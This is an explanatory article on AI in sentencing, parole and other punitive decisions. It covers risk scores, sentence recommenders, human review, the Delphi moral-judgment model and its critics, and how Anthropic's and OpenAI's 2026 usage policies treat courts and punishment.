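# AI moral judgment in sentencing and punishment: which uses are acceptable and why the deciding role is excluded

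## What a punitive decision involves and where AI can enter it

Courts, prisons and parole boards in several countries use software to help decide whether to hold people before trial, how to punish offenders and when to release prisoners. Some programs estimate the chance that an offender will commit another crime, and some propose a penalty. Court staff have also begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to search case law, summarise files and draft text. Anyone can describe a crime to a chatbot and ask what punishment fits. Developers, courts and legislators have mostly refused to let such systems decide a punishment, but they disagree about how much the systems may help the people who do.

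In a punitive decision, an authority imposes a penalty on a person for wrongdoing, or lengthens, shortens or ends that penalty. In criminal law the authority is the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes legal punishment as something "intended to be both burdensome and reprobative" that a body claiming the authority to punish imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime. A prison sentence is meant to both burden and condemn, which is why philosophers have long asked what could justify it. Taxes are also a burden, but that is not their purpose, and a parking ticket may deter bad parking without expressing much condemnation.

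### One burglary, from charge to release

Suppose the police arrest a man for breaking into a house with an accomplice and taking the family's jewellery, including a dead grandmother's ring. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Justice System* describes what happens next in the United States. The police pass the case to a prosecutor, who decides whether to charge him. If the prosecutor files no charge, the man goes free. Otherwise he comes before a judge or magistrate, who checks that there is probable cause to hold him and decides, then or at a later hearing, whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. Bail was traditionally meant to ensure that defendants returned to court, but many jurisdictions now also let judges detain people they consider dangerous. Judges often consider the defendant's drug use, address, job and family ties when they make this decision.

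The next decision is whether the man is guilty. If he pleads guilty and the judge accepts the plea, there is no trial. If he pleads not guilty to a serious charge, a jury decides the facts, unless he asks for a judge to do so alone. After a conviction the judge usually chooses the sentence, though in some jurisdictions a jury does, particularly in capital cases. The judge may read a probation agency's report on the man's background and a statement from the victims. A burglar's sentence can range from a fine or restitution, through probation, to prison. If he goes to prison, a parole board may release him early on conditions, and he may be sent back if he breaks them. Some legislatures have ruled out parole with fixed-length sentences.

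Sentencing and parole rulings are punitive decisions in the strict sense. Pretrial detention is not, because the defendant has not been convicted, but it takes away the same liberty, and American judges often have a risk score when they order it.

### What the judge has to settle

Sentencing an offender means deciding what exactly happened, how culpable the offender is, what purpose the punishment should serve, and what the penalty should be. Culpability is how much blame a person deserves for an act, given their intent, capacity and circumstances.

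An English burglary appeal shows how this grading works. According to Crimeline's *David Prendergrast-Scales [2019] EWCA Crim 1194*, the court found greater harm because of how much the victims had lost, and particularly because some of the items had substantial sentimental value. On culpability, it found a significant degree of planning, since two offenders had worked together in a professional way. Those findings put the offence in category 1 of the guideline then in force, with a starting point of three years and a range of two to six. Crimeline also describes another route to that range, which is to treat the burglary on its own as category 2 and then move up because of the offender's record. Once the court has chosen a category, the guideline sets the starting point. But to choose the category, the court has to judge how much losing a sentimental item matters, and it then has to choose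 a sentence within a four-year range.

The purpose of a punishment is harder to identify. In England and Wales, the *Sentencing Act 2020* requires courts sentencing most adults to have regard to five purposes: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation to the people affected by the crime. A court may pursue more than one of these purposes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains how they can conflict.

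If the aim is deterrence, the sentence should be severe enough to put people off burglary but lower than the sentence for graver crimes, so that a burglar has a reason to stop at burglary. If the aim is incapacitation, which means keeping a dangerous person where he cannot do harm, the sentence should last as long as the threat does, possibly far longer than the theft of some jewellery would seem to warrant. If it is rehabilitation, the sentence should take whatever form and length is most likely to change him, which could mean drug treatment outside prison. Under retribution, he should receive the penalty he deserves for the burglary, whatever he does next. This involves the principle of proportionality, which holds that the penalty should match the seriousness of the offence and the offender's culpability. On some accounts, the point of punishing is public condemnation, the community's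 formal statement that he did wrong.

Each aim has its critics. If reducing crime were all that mattered, it could in principle justify punishing an innocent person. Defenders answer that such cases hardly ever arise outside philosophy, and that officials do best to act as if punishing the innocent were always wrong. Critics reply that its wrongness would still depend on its effects. Retributivists have to explain why the guilty deserve to suffer and why the state should inflict the suffering. Those who justify punishment as condemnation have to explain why a conviction in open court is not enough without a prison term. H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, proposed a compromise that many writers still start from, in which crime reduction is the reason for having a system of punishment, and principles of justice limit whom it may punish and how harshly.

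### Forecasts and moral judgments

Deciding how to punish a burglar involves forecasts, questions of fact and moral questions. The forecasts include whether he will steal again, whether a treatment programme would help him, and whether a longer term would discourage other burglars. One question of fact is whether he broke the window. The moral questions include how much he is to blame, whether an old conviction should count against him a second time, and how many months of his liberty one prevented burglary is worth. Data on past offenders can help answer the moral questions but isn't enough to settle them.

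How much of a sentence a machine could work out, even in principle, depends on what punishment is for. Someone who thinks it exists only to reduce crime will see sentencing largely as forecasting, though somebody still has to decide how much prison time is justified for each crime prevented. A retributivist will give forecasts little or no role.

Bail is closest to pure forecasting. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2017), an economics working paper, describes the bail judge's legal task as narrow and measurable, which is to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct before trial. Sentencing judges also pursue aims that are hard to measure, such as the balance between retribution and mercy. Comparing their decisions with software's can therefore mislead if the comparison considers only risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*,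 a review of research on AI in judicial decisions. For example, a judge who imprisons a low-risk burglar may have assessed the risk correctly but think that he deserves prison.

A fact can also predict reoffending well but be a poor ground for blame. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* invokes the control principle, under which two people should not receive different moral assessments if they differ only in ways they cannot control. Risk tools typically use age, and young offenders tend to reoffend more. But a nineteen-year-old burglar did not choose his age, and many judges would count his youth in his favour.

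Whoever passes sentence also speaks with the authority of the whole political community because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, a criminal case is between that community and the defendant. How a sentence is passed matters as well as its length. The Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* suggests that victims and the public may accept a milder sentence more readily than a harsher one if the milder one recognises the harm and holds the offender to account while the harsher one seems perfunctory.

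### Four roles for a machine

The most modest role for AI is finding and summarising information. The burglary file may hold witness statements, a probation report, a criminal record and a letter from the family, and a language model can summarise the file or look up the relevant guideline. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. It splits text into fragments called tokens and uses the tokens so far to calculate how probable each possible next token is. The program picks one, with an adjustable amount of randomness, and repeats the process. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, a legal case study, points out that training on text does not optimise a model for legal reasoning as such, and that performance drops on tasks unlike anything in the training text.

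Spain permits such models to summarise and to support drafting, but forbids AI to issue final decisions. Even the permitted uses can lead to errors. The same case study describes two American federal judges who had to withdraw rulings. In one, an intern's research with ChatGPT had produced fabricated quotations from cases, and in the other, a clerk's draft written with Perplexity referred to parties unconnected to the dispute. Lawyers caught those errors, but an omission is harder to catch. If the summary of the burglary file leaves out whose ring it was, the judge misses the kind of fact that helped move the 2019 English case into the top category.

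A machine can instead score a single factor, usually risk. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to be rearrested or reconvicted within a set time. The software compares data about him with the records of people "like" him, in the phrase of *Precision justice*, an article on data in health and justice. Most of these tools are simpler than the label "AI" implies. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors, and its designers appear to have set the points with logistic regression, a long-established method for estimating how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one criminal justice tool in use that relied on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

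The scores have some power to predict reoffending. Researchers often measure this with a statistic called the AUC, which is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Studies of sentencing tools that included more than 500 people found values from 0.57 to 0.75. These figures rely on an imperfect measure of reoffending, since many crimes never reach the police and arrests depend partly on where the police look.

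A probability also has to be turned into a label before it is much use in court, and choosing the cut-off is a moral decision that the data alone can't settle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool gives 40 offenders a 20% chance of reoffending, another 40 a 35% chance, and another 20 a 60% chance, and that these estimates are exactly right. Then 34 of the 100 will reoffend and 66 will not. If "high risk" starts at 50%, the label applies to 12 of the 34 who will reoffend and 8 of the 66 who won't, a false positive rate of 12%. If it starts at 30%, the label applies to 26 of the 34, but the false positive rate rises to 52%. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that a classification can also work socially as a judgment of character, even though the model condemns nobody, and that by shutting people out of opportunities it may help bring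 about what it predicts.

A sentence recommender proposes a particular penalty or range for a particular offender, such as thirty months for the burglar. Programmers can build one by encoding the written rules of a guideline. They can also train it on past judgments, so that it identifies the facts that influenced earlier courts and predicts what a court would do with a new case. *A model for predicting court decisions on child custody* dates research on predicting rulings to the late 1950s. A recommender trained on past judgments estimates what the judge's colleagues would have imposed. If they have been too hard on burglars, its recommendation will be too hard as well, and predicting their sentences more accurately will not correct this. A language model also acts as a sentence recommender when someone asks it how long a sentence should be.

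A sentence recommendation covers much more than a risk score does. A recommendation of thirty months already includes judgments about harm, blame and which aim of punishment should take priority, and the judge may have no way to see them.

In the deciding role, the machine's conclusion would settle the case, and thirty months would become the burglar's sentence without anyone else having to agree. In the practice Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a human still makes the final decision, with or without advice from a tool.

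### Review by a person

An AI output is a recommendation rather than a decision only if it receives human review, which means that a person with the knowledge and authority to reject it examines it before it takes effect. A clerk who may not change the output can't provide that review, and neither can a judge who doesn't know what went into it.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) describe the hope behind the arrangement, which is that the human will add information the algorithm lacks and correct its bad predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's forecast as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. They write the judge's forecast as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant things that nobody entered in the database, such as the burglar's remorse, and ε is noise from things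 like his demeanour or her own tiredness. Her review improves the forecast when U improves it more than ε worsens it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* lists conditions that encourage it in courts: time pressure, interfaces that let a user accept a draft with one click, and no indication of which passages a machine wrote. The designers of small claims pilots in Singapore have tried to slow people down with checklists, requests for a justification, and suggestions that stay hidden until a human has written an outline. How judges respond to risk scores is a separate empirical question, and in the American studies so far, they often override the scores.

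### Arbitrators, and punishment outside the courts

An arbitrator, strictly speaking, is a private decision-maker whom the parties to a dispute have agreed to obey, though people often use "legal arbitrator" for anyone or anything that decides a legal matter. Two companies that disagree about an unpaid invoice can appoint one, whose power comes from their agreement. The burglar has made no such agreement with the state, and the court's power over him does not depend on one. An argument for letting software arbitrate a commercial dispute rests on the parties' consent, so it does not carry over to letting software sentence him.

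Plenty of punishment, in the everyday sense, happens outside court. A school suspends a pupil for fighting, an employer dismisses a worker for theft, or a benefits office cuts a claimant's payments after a missed appointment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg classed demotions, failing grades and parking tickets as penalties that fall short of punishment because they do not condemn, but dismissal for theft plainly does. The head teacher, the manager and the benefits official must decide, as a judge does, what happened, how far the person is to blame, what the sanction is meant to achieve and how heavy it should be, usually with fewer safeguards. The body that brings the accusation often decides it too, the standard of proof is generally lower than in a criminal trial, and the accused seldom has a lawyer. A risk score or a recommended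 sanction can enter these decisions in the same four roles, with fewer people in a position to notice if it is wrong.

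## Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgments

Unlike risk tools, which learn from the records of past offenders, Delphi learned from people's opinions about right and wrong. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, released it in 2021 to test whether a language model could learn ordinary morality from examples. A user types in an act, such as ignoring a friend's phone call, and Delphi returns a label (good, bad or neutral) and a short comment such as "It's rude". AI2 did not design Delphi for courts, but judges have to form moral opinions about what offenders did, and Delphi shows how much accurate predictions of such opinions would help a court decide a sentence.

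### Training on moral opinions

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used a version with extra training on commonsense questions, because many moral judgments depend on knowing how the world works. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million items that each pair a situation or statement with a judgment. Many of the situations came from the advice column *Dear Abby* and from Reddit, including the forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, supplied most of the judgments.

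The 1.7 million figure overstates how many separate opinions people gave. The largest source held 292,000 short rules (for example, that it's rude to run a blender at 5am), which the researchers turned into about 1.45 million items. They rephrased statements as questions, added background details, and created reversed versions of rules so the model could learn to disagree with them.

The crowdworkers were also a narrow group. The 2025 journal version, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describes them as mainly educated, white and American. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, although people there consider it unclean.

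Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a detailed critique of the project, write down what this kind of training tries to minimise:

−Σ log p(j | s)

Here s is a situation, j is a crowdworker's judgment of it, and p(j | s) is the probability that the model assigns to that judgment. The total grows when the model gives the crowdworker's answer a low probability, whether or not that answer was right.

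Delphi's judgments change with context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers also wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of added detail. When a detail changed people's judgment, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction, but agreement on both direction and size was 74.5%.

### How often it matched people

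The journal version reports that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on examples it had not seen in training. The text describes this as agreement with the crowdworkers' labels, but a figure caption says that annotators evaluated 1,000 examples. These are different tests, since an annotator may find an answer plausible even if it differs from the original label.

Scores above 90% also depend on merging two of the three labels. In the 2021 evaluation, Delphi judged 92.6% of unseen situations correctly when good and neutral counted as one category, and 79.6% when they counted separately. A program that always gave the more common of the two labels left after merging would have scored about 66%. Human raters accepted 80.6% of Delphi's comments on 2,160 harder questions from early demo users and crowdworkers.

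The journal version compares Delphi with three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored between 60.2% and 79.5% without examples in their prompts. Those models are now old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. It also favored Delphi, which had trained on the Norm Bank. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers added examples to its prompt.

To test for bias, Jiang and colleagues took 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and filled in the names of 213 groups. This produced 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right, so they counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences, or about 105. For groups defined by wealth or class, the rate was 6.07%, with the worst results for poor and homeless people. Delphi made no errors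 for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi seems to have treated some of the original sentences as factual claims, and homeless people do often go without things they have a right to. A court must not confuse how people treat homeless defendants with what those defendants deserve.

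### The public demo and its warnings

The public demo, Ask Delphi, launched on October 14, 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). AI2's newsletter (2021) gives the month as November and reports millions of inputs in the first few weeks. The Verge thought the demo showed why "we shouldn't trust software with questions of morality". Downes (2021), in *Ask Delphi*, found the answers generally good, but some poor on trickier questions. The AI Incident Database's *Allen Institute for AI* page lists an incident of racially biased answers, dated October 22.

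The journal version mentions "black people walking towards you at night" and "mass genocide for greater good" among the queries that Delphi got wrong. To improve the model, the researchers selected 78,131 queries from the demo, had at least three annotators check each answer, and trained a new version on the results. The new version's error rate on the original rights sentences was 0.7%, about half of Delphi's.

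The demo also carried warnings. On October 17, Downes quoted its description of Delphi as a "computational model for descriptive ethics", meaning a model of what people believe is right, which may differ from what is right. By October 20 a blog, Sources and Methods (2021), had quoted a plainer statement that the outputs "should not be used for advice". The 2021 paper says that both the model and the demo are for research only and are not meant to give people moral advice. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions. They left it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor might one day give such advice.

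Neither paper mentions courts or punishment in its statement about intended use. The limit on moral advice would cover a judge who asked Delphi about a criminal sentence, but only as it covers anyone seeking moral advice, including someone asking about a quarrel with a flatmate.

### The case against predicting morality

Talat and colleagues argue that any model like Delphi is unsafe, however accurate it becomes. Averaging people's answers works for factual questions, as in a contest where the average of many guesses came very close to the true weight of an ox. But there is no measurement to check an average moral opinion against. In some parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on local opinion could learn to rate discrimination against Roma as acceptable. Moral opinion also changes, as it did about slavery, and Talat and colleagues think it changes through open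 disagreement with the majority.

A single label hides that disagreement. For example, if 55 out of 100 people call one act wrong and 99 out of 100 call another wrong, the probabilities inside the model may reflect the difference, but the user could see "It's wrong" both times. The neutral label doesn't solve this, because it means that an act is a matter of individual choice, and people can be bitterly divided over an act that hardly any of them would call optional. ETHICS, one of the datasets used to train Delphi, also excludes divisive topics by design, including capital punishment.

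Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi only describes morality. Delphi outputs "It's wrong", which is a verdict whatever its makers intended, whereas a survey might report that 80% of people disapprove of something. Wide variety in the data is a strength in a survey, but a single consistent set of moral rules can't contain opinions that contradict each other. Nobody takes responsibility for the verdict either, since the crowdworkers have no control over how the model recombines their answers and it makes no sense to hold the model responsible.

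In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues cite this critique and reply that people's moral systems have much in common. They point to evidence from comparative law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy, and suggest that machines may be able to learn what is widely shared. They also accept that popular opinion needs correcting, following the American philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed that philosophers look for patterns in people's judgments about particular cases, and he later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgments.

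Delphi's developers built an experimental hybrid to show how the model might be combined with explicit moral rules. The hybrid splits a query into parts, rewords it, and collects judgments on the different versions from Delphi and from rules based on ten moral principles, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the largest set of judgments that don't contradict each other and takes a majority vote. The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on morally charged queries from Delphi's demo, and 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank.

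This only partly answers the objection. In the hybrid, Delphi's prediction about the whole query has three times the weight of a rule. The researchers chose the weights by testing them on development data, and in their published tests an answer counts as correct if it agrees with annotators. Popular opinion therefore still influences when a principle may overrule it. The reply also leaves open who would be accountable for a wrong judgment. Shared morality helps most with questions such as whether killing or stealing is wrong, which a sentencing judge seldom has to ask.

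### From "it's wrong" to two years in prison

Suppose the two burglars from the earlier example are in court. The older man, who is 35, chose the house and spent weeks planning the break-in. His accomplice is 19 and says the older man threatened to hurt his brother unless he came along. Both men climbed in and carried out jewellery. Nearly everyone would say the burglary was wrong, and Delphi would very probably predict that judgment correctly. The court would still have most of its work to do in deciding whether either man deserves two years.

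A court has to establish what happened, whereas Delphi takes whatever the user types as true. Its answer may soften if the description includes the threat, but it can't take the threat into account if the description leaves it out. In court, the prosecution can test the claim that there was a threat against phone records or the older man's evidence. Anyone writing a one-line description for Delphi would have to settle that dispute first.

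The court has to judge the men as well as the act. If the threat was real, the younger man is less to blame for the same burglary. Delphi did not separate these two judgments well. Jiang and colleagues list its answers about theft among its limitations. It labelled stealing money to feed your hungry children as bad but commented "It's understandable", and it commented "It's okay" on stealing money if you are bored. The researchers argue that a machine should avoid endorsing illegal acts even when people sympathise with the motive. A court can convict a parent who steals to feed hungry children and then pass a lighter sentence. One of Delphi's source datasets, Scruples, recorded whom readers blamed in real-life stories, but Jiang and colleagues used a different part of it, in which annotators compared pairs of actions.

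After deciding how much each man is to blame, the court has to set the length of his prison sentence. The 2021 version of Delphi could predict which of two acts people would find more acceptable, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Even a perfect ranking would only show that the older man should get a longer sentence than the younger one. Two months and one month would fit that ranking, but so would ten years and five. To choose between them, the court has to decide how much prison time a given amount of blame deserves, and whether deterrence or rehabilitation should change the total.

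Researchers could instead ask the public for a number of months and train a model on the answers. They have already tested newer language models on cases written for judges. But such a model would still only predict what people would choose, such as 24 months for a burglary. That prediction would be of some interest to anyone who thinks punishment expresses the community's condemnation, because it suggests how strongly the community condemns burglary. It would be more useful to a legislature setting the range for all burglaries than to a judge sentencing a particular 19-year-old unknown to the respondents. The respondents would also have to represent the right community, since a court in Leeds has no reason to follow American crowdworkers.

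Even if the older man deserved exactly two years in prison, that would not entitle just anyone to imprison him. If the family he robbed locked him in their cellar for two years, they would be committing a serious crime. The court may imprison him because the law gives it that power, although philosophers disagree about what justifies it. Where a jury chooses the sentence, ordinary people's moral opinions do determine the punishment, but the jurors have heard the evidence about this offender and the law has given them the decision. The crowdworkers behind Delphi were paid to label short descriptions of other people's behaviour, and nobody gave them a say in anyone's punishment.

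## What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid in courts and punishment

Delphi's developers asked people not to treat its moral judgments as advice. Companies that sell language models can enforce limits on use, because customers must accept a usage policy and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both brought new policies into force in November 2026. Neither company lets a model sentence anyone on its own. Anthropic also forbids using a model to suggest a sentence to a judge, which OpenAI can accept.

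### Barring the suggestion, or barring the missing human

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to use Claude to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes". Its examples include decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, detain, prosecute or sentence someone, and to grant or revoke early or conditional release. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the policy took effect on 12 November. The policy applies to everyone who types something into Claude, including through another company's product. A judge who asks Claude how long to imprison a defendant breaks the rule, and so does a firm that sells courts a sentence recommender built on Claude.

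The judge would break the rule even if she reviewed the answer carefully, and even if Claude suggested a lighter sentence than she had in mind. For some other decisions, Anthropic does not require human review when the result wholly favours the person concerned, such as when an insurer pays a claim. It makes no such exception for releasing a prisoner early.

Courts may still use Claude for legal research and analysis, as long as they don't use that work for a forbidden purpose. Outside criminal justice, Anthropic also allows Claude to recommend the outcome of a civil, administrative or arbitral matter, on two conditions. First, a qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, any licence the law requires, and the authority to change the recommendation. Second, the user must tell the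 person affected that AI helped produce the recommendation. The same conditions apply when a school suspends a student, an employer disciplines a worker or an agency stops someone's benefits.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, by contrast forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". A high-stakes action is any decision or other step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, and the sensitive areas include law, education and law enforcement. OpenAI also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", wording close to that of a ban in the European Union's AI Act. Customers need OpenAI's approval before using its models for law enforcement, intelligence or national security.

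Suppose the judge in the burglary case asks a model for a prison term, the model suggests thirty months, and she thinks it over and imposes twenty-four. If the model was Claude, she broke Anthropic's policy by using it to get a suggestion. The use is acceptable under OpenAI's policy because she thought the answer over, though she may have needed approval first. If the court's software had copied "thirty months" into the order without anyone reading it, that would have broken both policies.

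OpenAI gives more detail in a separate document, *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which covers national security and law enforcement. In it, OpenAI refuses to support systems that "make or automatically trigger" decisions with direct consequences for an identifiable person's liberty or legal status. The words "automatically trigger" mean the rule can cover risk scores. If a system denied parole to every prisoner who scored above a cut-off, the model would only produce the score, but the score would trigger the denial.

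### Six uses under both policies

The table applies the two policies to six uses. "Approval" means OpenAI's approval for law enforcement purposes.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a pre-sentence report | Probably yes | Yes, perhaps with approval |
| Researching sentencing law | Yes, for a court | Yes, perhaps with approval |
| Suggesting a prison term | No | Yes with human review, perhaps with approval |
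| Recommending parole | No | Yes with human review, perhaps with approval, subject to the limits on crime prediction |
| Recommending an arbitral award | Yes, with qualified review and disclosure | Yes, with human review |
| Recommending a student's suspension | Yes, with qualified review and disclosure | Yes, with human review |

OpenAI does not say whether a criminal court's work counts as law enforcement. In its principles, it lists courts with regulators, auditors and lawmakers as bodies that should be able to oversee how governments use AI, which suggests it sees courts as separate from the agencies it wants to vet. But in the same document it singles out "deprivation of liberty" as a decision that needs human judgment, and criminal courts order more of that than any other body. A prison service or probation office looks closer to law enforcement than a judge does. A cautious court would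 ask OpenAI before using its models.

Anthropic's policy is hard to apply to summaries of pre-sentence reports. A probation officer writes the report and may end it with a proposed sentence. If Claude reports that the officer proposes a community order, the suggestion is the officer's, but if Claude adds that prison looks unavoidable, it has suggested a sentence itself. Many summaries will fall between the two, because choosing which facts to include already favours one outcome. Anthropic exempts internal summaries and drafts from its review and disclosure conditions, but that exemption belongs to the section on permitted recommendations and doesn't lift the ban on criminal justice decisions.

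Legal research has a similar grey area. Claude can tell a judge what sentencing range a guideline sets for each category of burglary. But she might instead paste in the facts of a case and ask which category they fit. Claude would then have to judge how much the harm matters, such as the loss of a grandmother's ring, and its answer would give her a starting point for the sentence. That could be legal analysis by a court, which Anthropic allows, or a suggestion about the sentence, which it forbids. The permission for research doesn't resolve this, because it excludes research that serves a forbidden purpose.

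Anthropic's policy also leaves it unclear whether a defence lawyer may use Claude to argue for a particular sentence. A lawyer who asks Claude to draft a plea for eighteen months is using it to suggest a sentence to a court. In its permission for legal research, Anthropic mentions courts and law enforcement agencies but not the defence. Elsewhere, it lets people use Claude to prepare legal documents for a client if someone qualified reviews them. The sensible reading is that the lawyer is making the suggestion, and that Anthropic wanted to stop officials from getting their decisions from Claude. Still, the ban applies to all users, and its wording doesn't distinguish between arguing to a judge and advising one.

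OpenAI's limit on crime prediction matters most for parole, where the board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend. A tool that relied only on his age and personality would break the rule. A tool that also used his convictions and conduct in prison might not, depending on what "profiling" means, which OpenAI doesn't define. Most risk scores compare a person with the records of similar people, which is profiling in the ordinary sense. It is also unclear whether "solely" applies to profiling or only to personal traits. If it applies only to personal traits, and "profiling" has its ordinary meaning, OpenAI has banned most of the risk scores that courts use now.

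Anthropic may not forbid every risk score either. An estimate that a prisoner has a 60% chance of rearrest is a forecast, and the parole board still has to decide what to do. But the board asks for the forecast to help it decide on release, so the number may work as a suggestion. Anthropic separately bans predictive policing, and it bans scoring people for trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent. A reoffending score might count as either, though neither describes it exactly.

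It is unclear whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules cover an arbitral award when both parties are companies. Anthropic wrote its review and disclosure conditions to protect individuals, and it exempts business operations that "do not advise or decide about a specific individual". A dispute between two companies over an unpaid invoice may involve no such individual, so an arbitrator could claim that the conditions don't apply, even though Anthropic lists arbitral matters by name. OpenAI's definition is also unclear, because it refers to the rights of "a person" without saying whether a company is one. OpenAI also has no general rule that the parties must be told about the use of AI.

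Both companies' policies are clear in the student's case. If one pupil breaks another's nose, the head teacher may ask Claude whether to suspend him, provided that she reviews the answer properly and tells him that she used AI. A police officer may not ask Claude whether to charge him for the same act. Many other punishments are harder to classify. A prison disciplinary hearing may be administrative in form, but a prisoner can lose his early release as a result. Some places treat proceedings against juveniles as civil even when they can end in detention. Under Anthropic's policy, whether Claude may make a recommendation depends on how the proceeding is classified. Someone running a prison disciplinary hearing would do best to assume that Claude may not, since Anthropic's ban explicitly includes the revocation of early release.

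### From "parole or sentencing decisions" to "make or suggest"

Anthropic's rule began as one entry in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September and listed uses that it forbade to businesses. The entry read "Criminal justice decisions. Eligibility for parole or sentencing decisions." The neighbouring entries on loans, jobs and housing forbade only automated decisions, so the criminal justice entry, which had no such qualification, was already stricter.

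The same policy banned all law enforcement uses, with exceptions for American agencies. They could use Claude for office work such as accounting and summarising documents, and for analysing data to find missing persons.

In June 2024 Anthropic extended its criminal justice ban from businesses to all users. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade them to "make determinations on criminal justice applications", including decisions about parole or sentencing. The policy also lifted the outright ban on automated decisions about loans, jobs and housing, allowing them if a qualified professional reviewed them and the business disclosed its use of AI. Anthropic has since kept criminal justice under separate rules from these other decisions. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced that police in more countries could use Claude for tasks such as call centre support.

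Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) admitted that users sometimes found it hard to tell which uses its list of police exceptions permitted. The company rewrote the language on law enforcement but said it had not changed what was allowed.

The change from "make determinations" to "make or suggest" matters more for a judge. Under the 2024 wording, she could have argued that Claude only suggested thirty months and that she made the determination herself. She can't argue that now. Anthropic may not see this as a new restriction, since it describes most of the 2026 changes as clarifications of existing rules. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, says that Claude may not decide or recommend whom to investigate, arrest or charge, but doesn't mention sentencing.

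OpenAI's central rule has changed less. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already forbade automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that included law enforcement. The 2026 version replaced "decisions" with "actions" and explained the term, so the rule now also covers submissions and other intermediate steps. This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. An agent that files a document with a court may not have decided anything, but the filing can still cause someone to lose a right.

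### Stated reasons and guesses

OpenAI has explained its rule more fully than Anthropic has. OpenAI says in its principles that people must keep real judgment over critical decisions and remain legally accountable and morally responsible for the outcome. It worries that human reviewers may defer to a system, lack time to check it, or not understand it well enough to step in, so it says it will consider whether a system allows real human judgment as well as whether a person is formally involved. It also says that AI can concentrate state power and worsen the harm from government mistakes.

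Anthropic's stated reasons are more general. It wants its policy to prevent real-world harm, and in the 2023 version it warned that models can produce inaccurate or biased content. When it introduced wider conditions for high-risk uses in 2024, it said that some decisions have significant consequences for people and need specialised expertise. These reasons apply to arbitration as well as sentencing, yet Anthropic allows recommendations in arbitration. It does not explain in the current policy or in the 2024 and 2025 announcements why suggesting a sentence is worse than suggesting an arbitration award.

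OpenAI's worry about reviewers supports Anthropic's rule better than OpenAI's own. If a busy judge tends to defer to the number she is shown, her review doesn't protect the defendant much, and the surest remedy is not to show her the number. But busy arbitrators and head teachers may defer to a number too. To justify treating sentencing differently, Anthropic would need another reason, such as the severity of prison or the fact that the defendant, unlike a party to an arbitration, never agreed to the judge's authority.

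Anthropic's stricter rule also has a drawback. An unusually harsh judge might never realize that she is, and a suggestion based on her colleagues' sentences could show her. The rule forbids such suggestions, however carefully she would use them. She could still ask for published sentencing statistics, because Anthropic permits aggregated analysis, but a model could not use them to propose a sentence for the defendant in front of her.

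Outsiders have suggested liability as another motive. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson, connects both companies' rules to lawsuits over chatbots and to new state laws, such as an Illinois law against AI therapy without a licensed professional. That evidence concerns professional advice, so it is a guess that concern about liability also shaped the rules on courts. Reputation is another plausible motive, since a company would probably not want its product named in an appeal against a long prison sentence, but neither company gives it as a reason.

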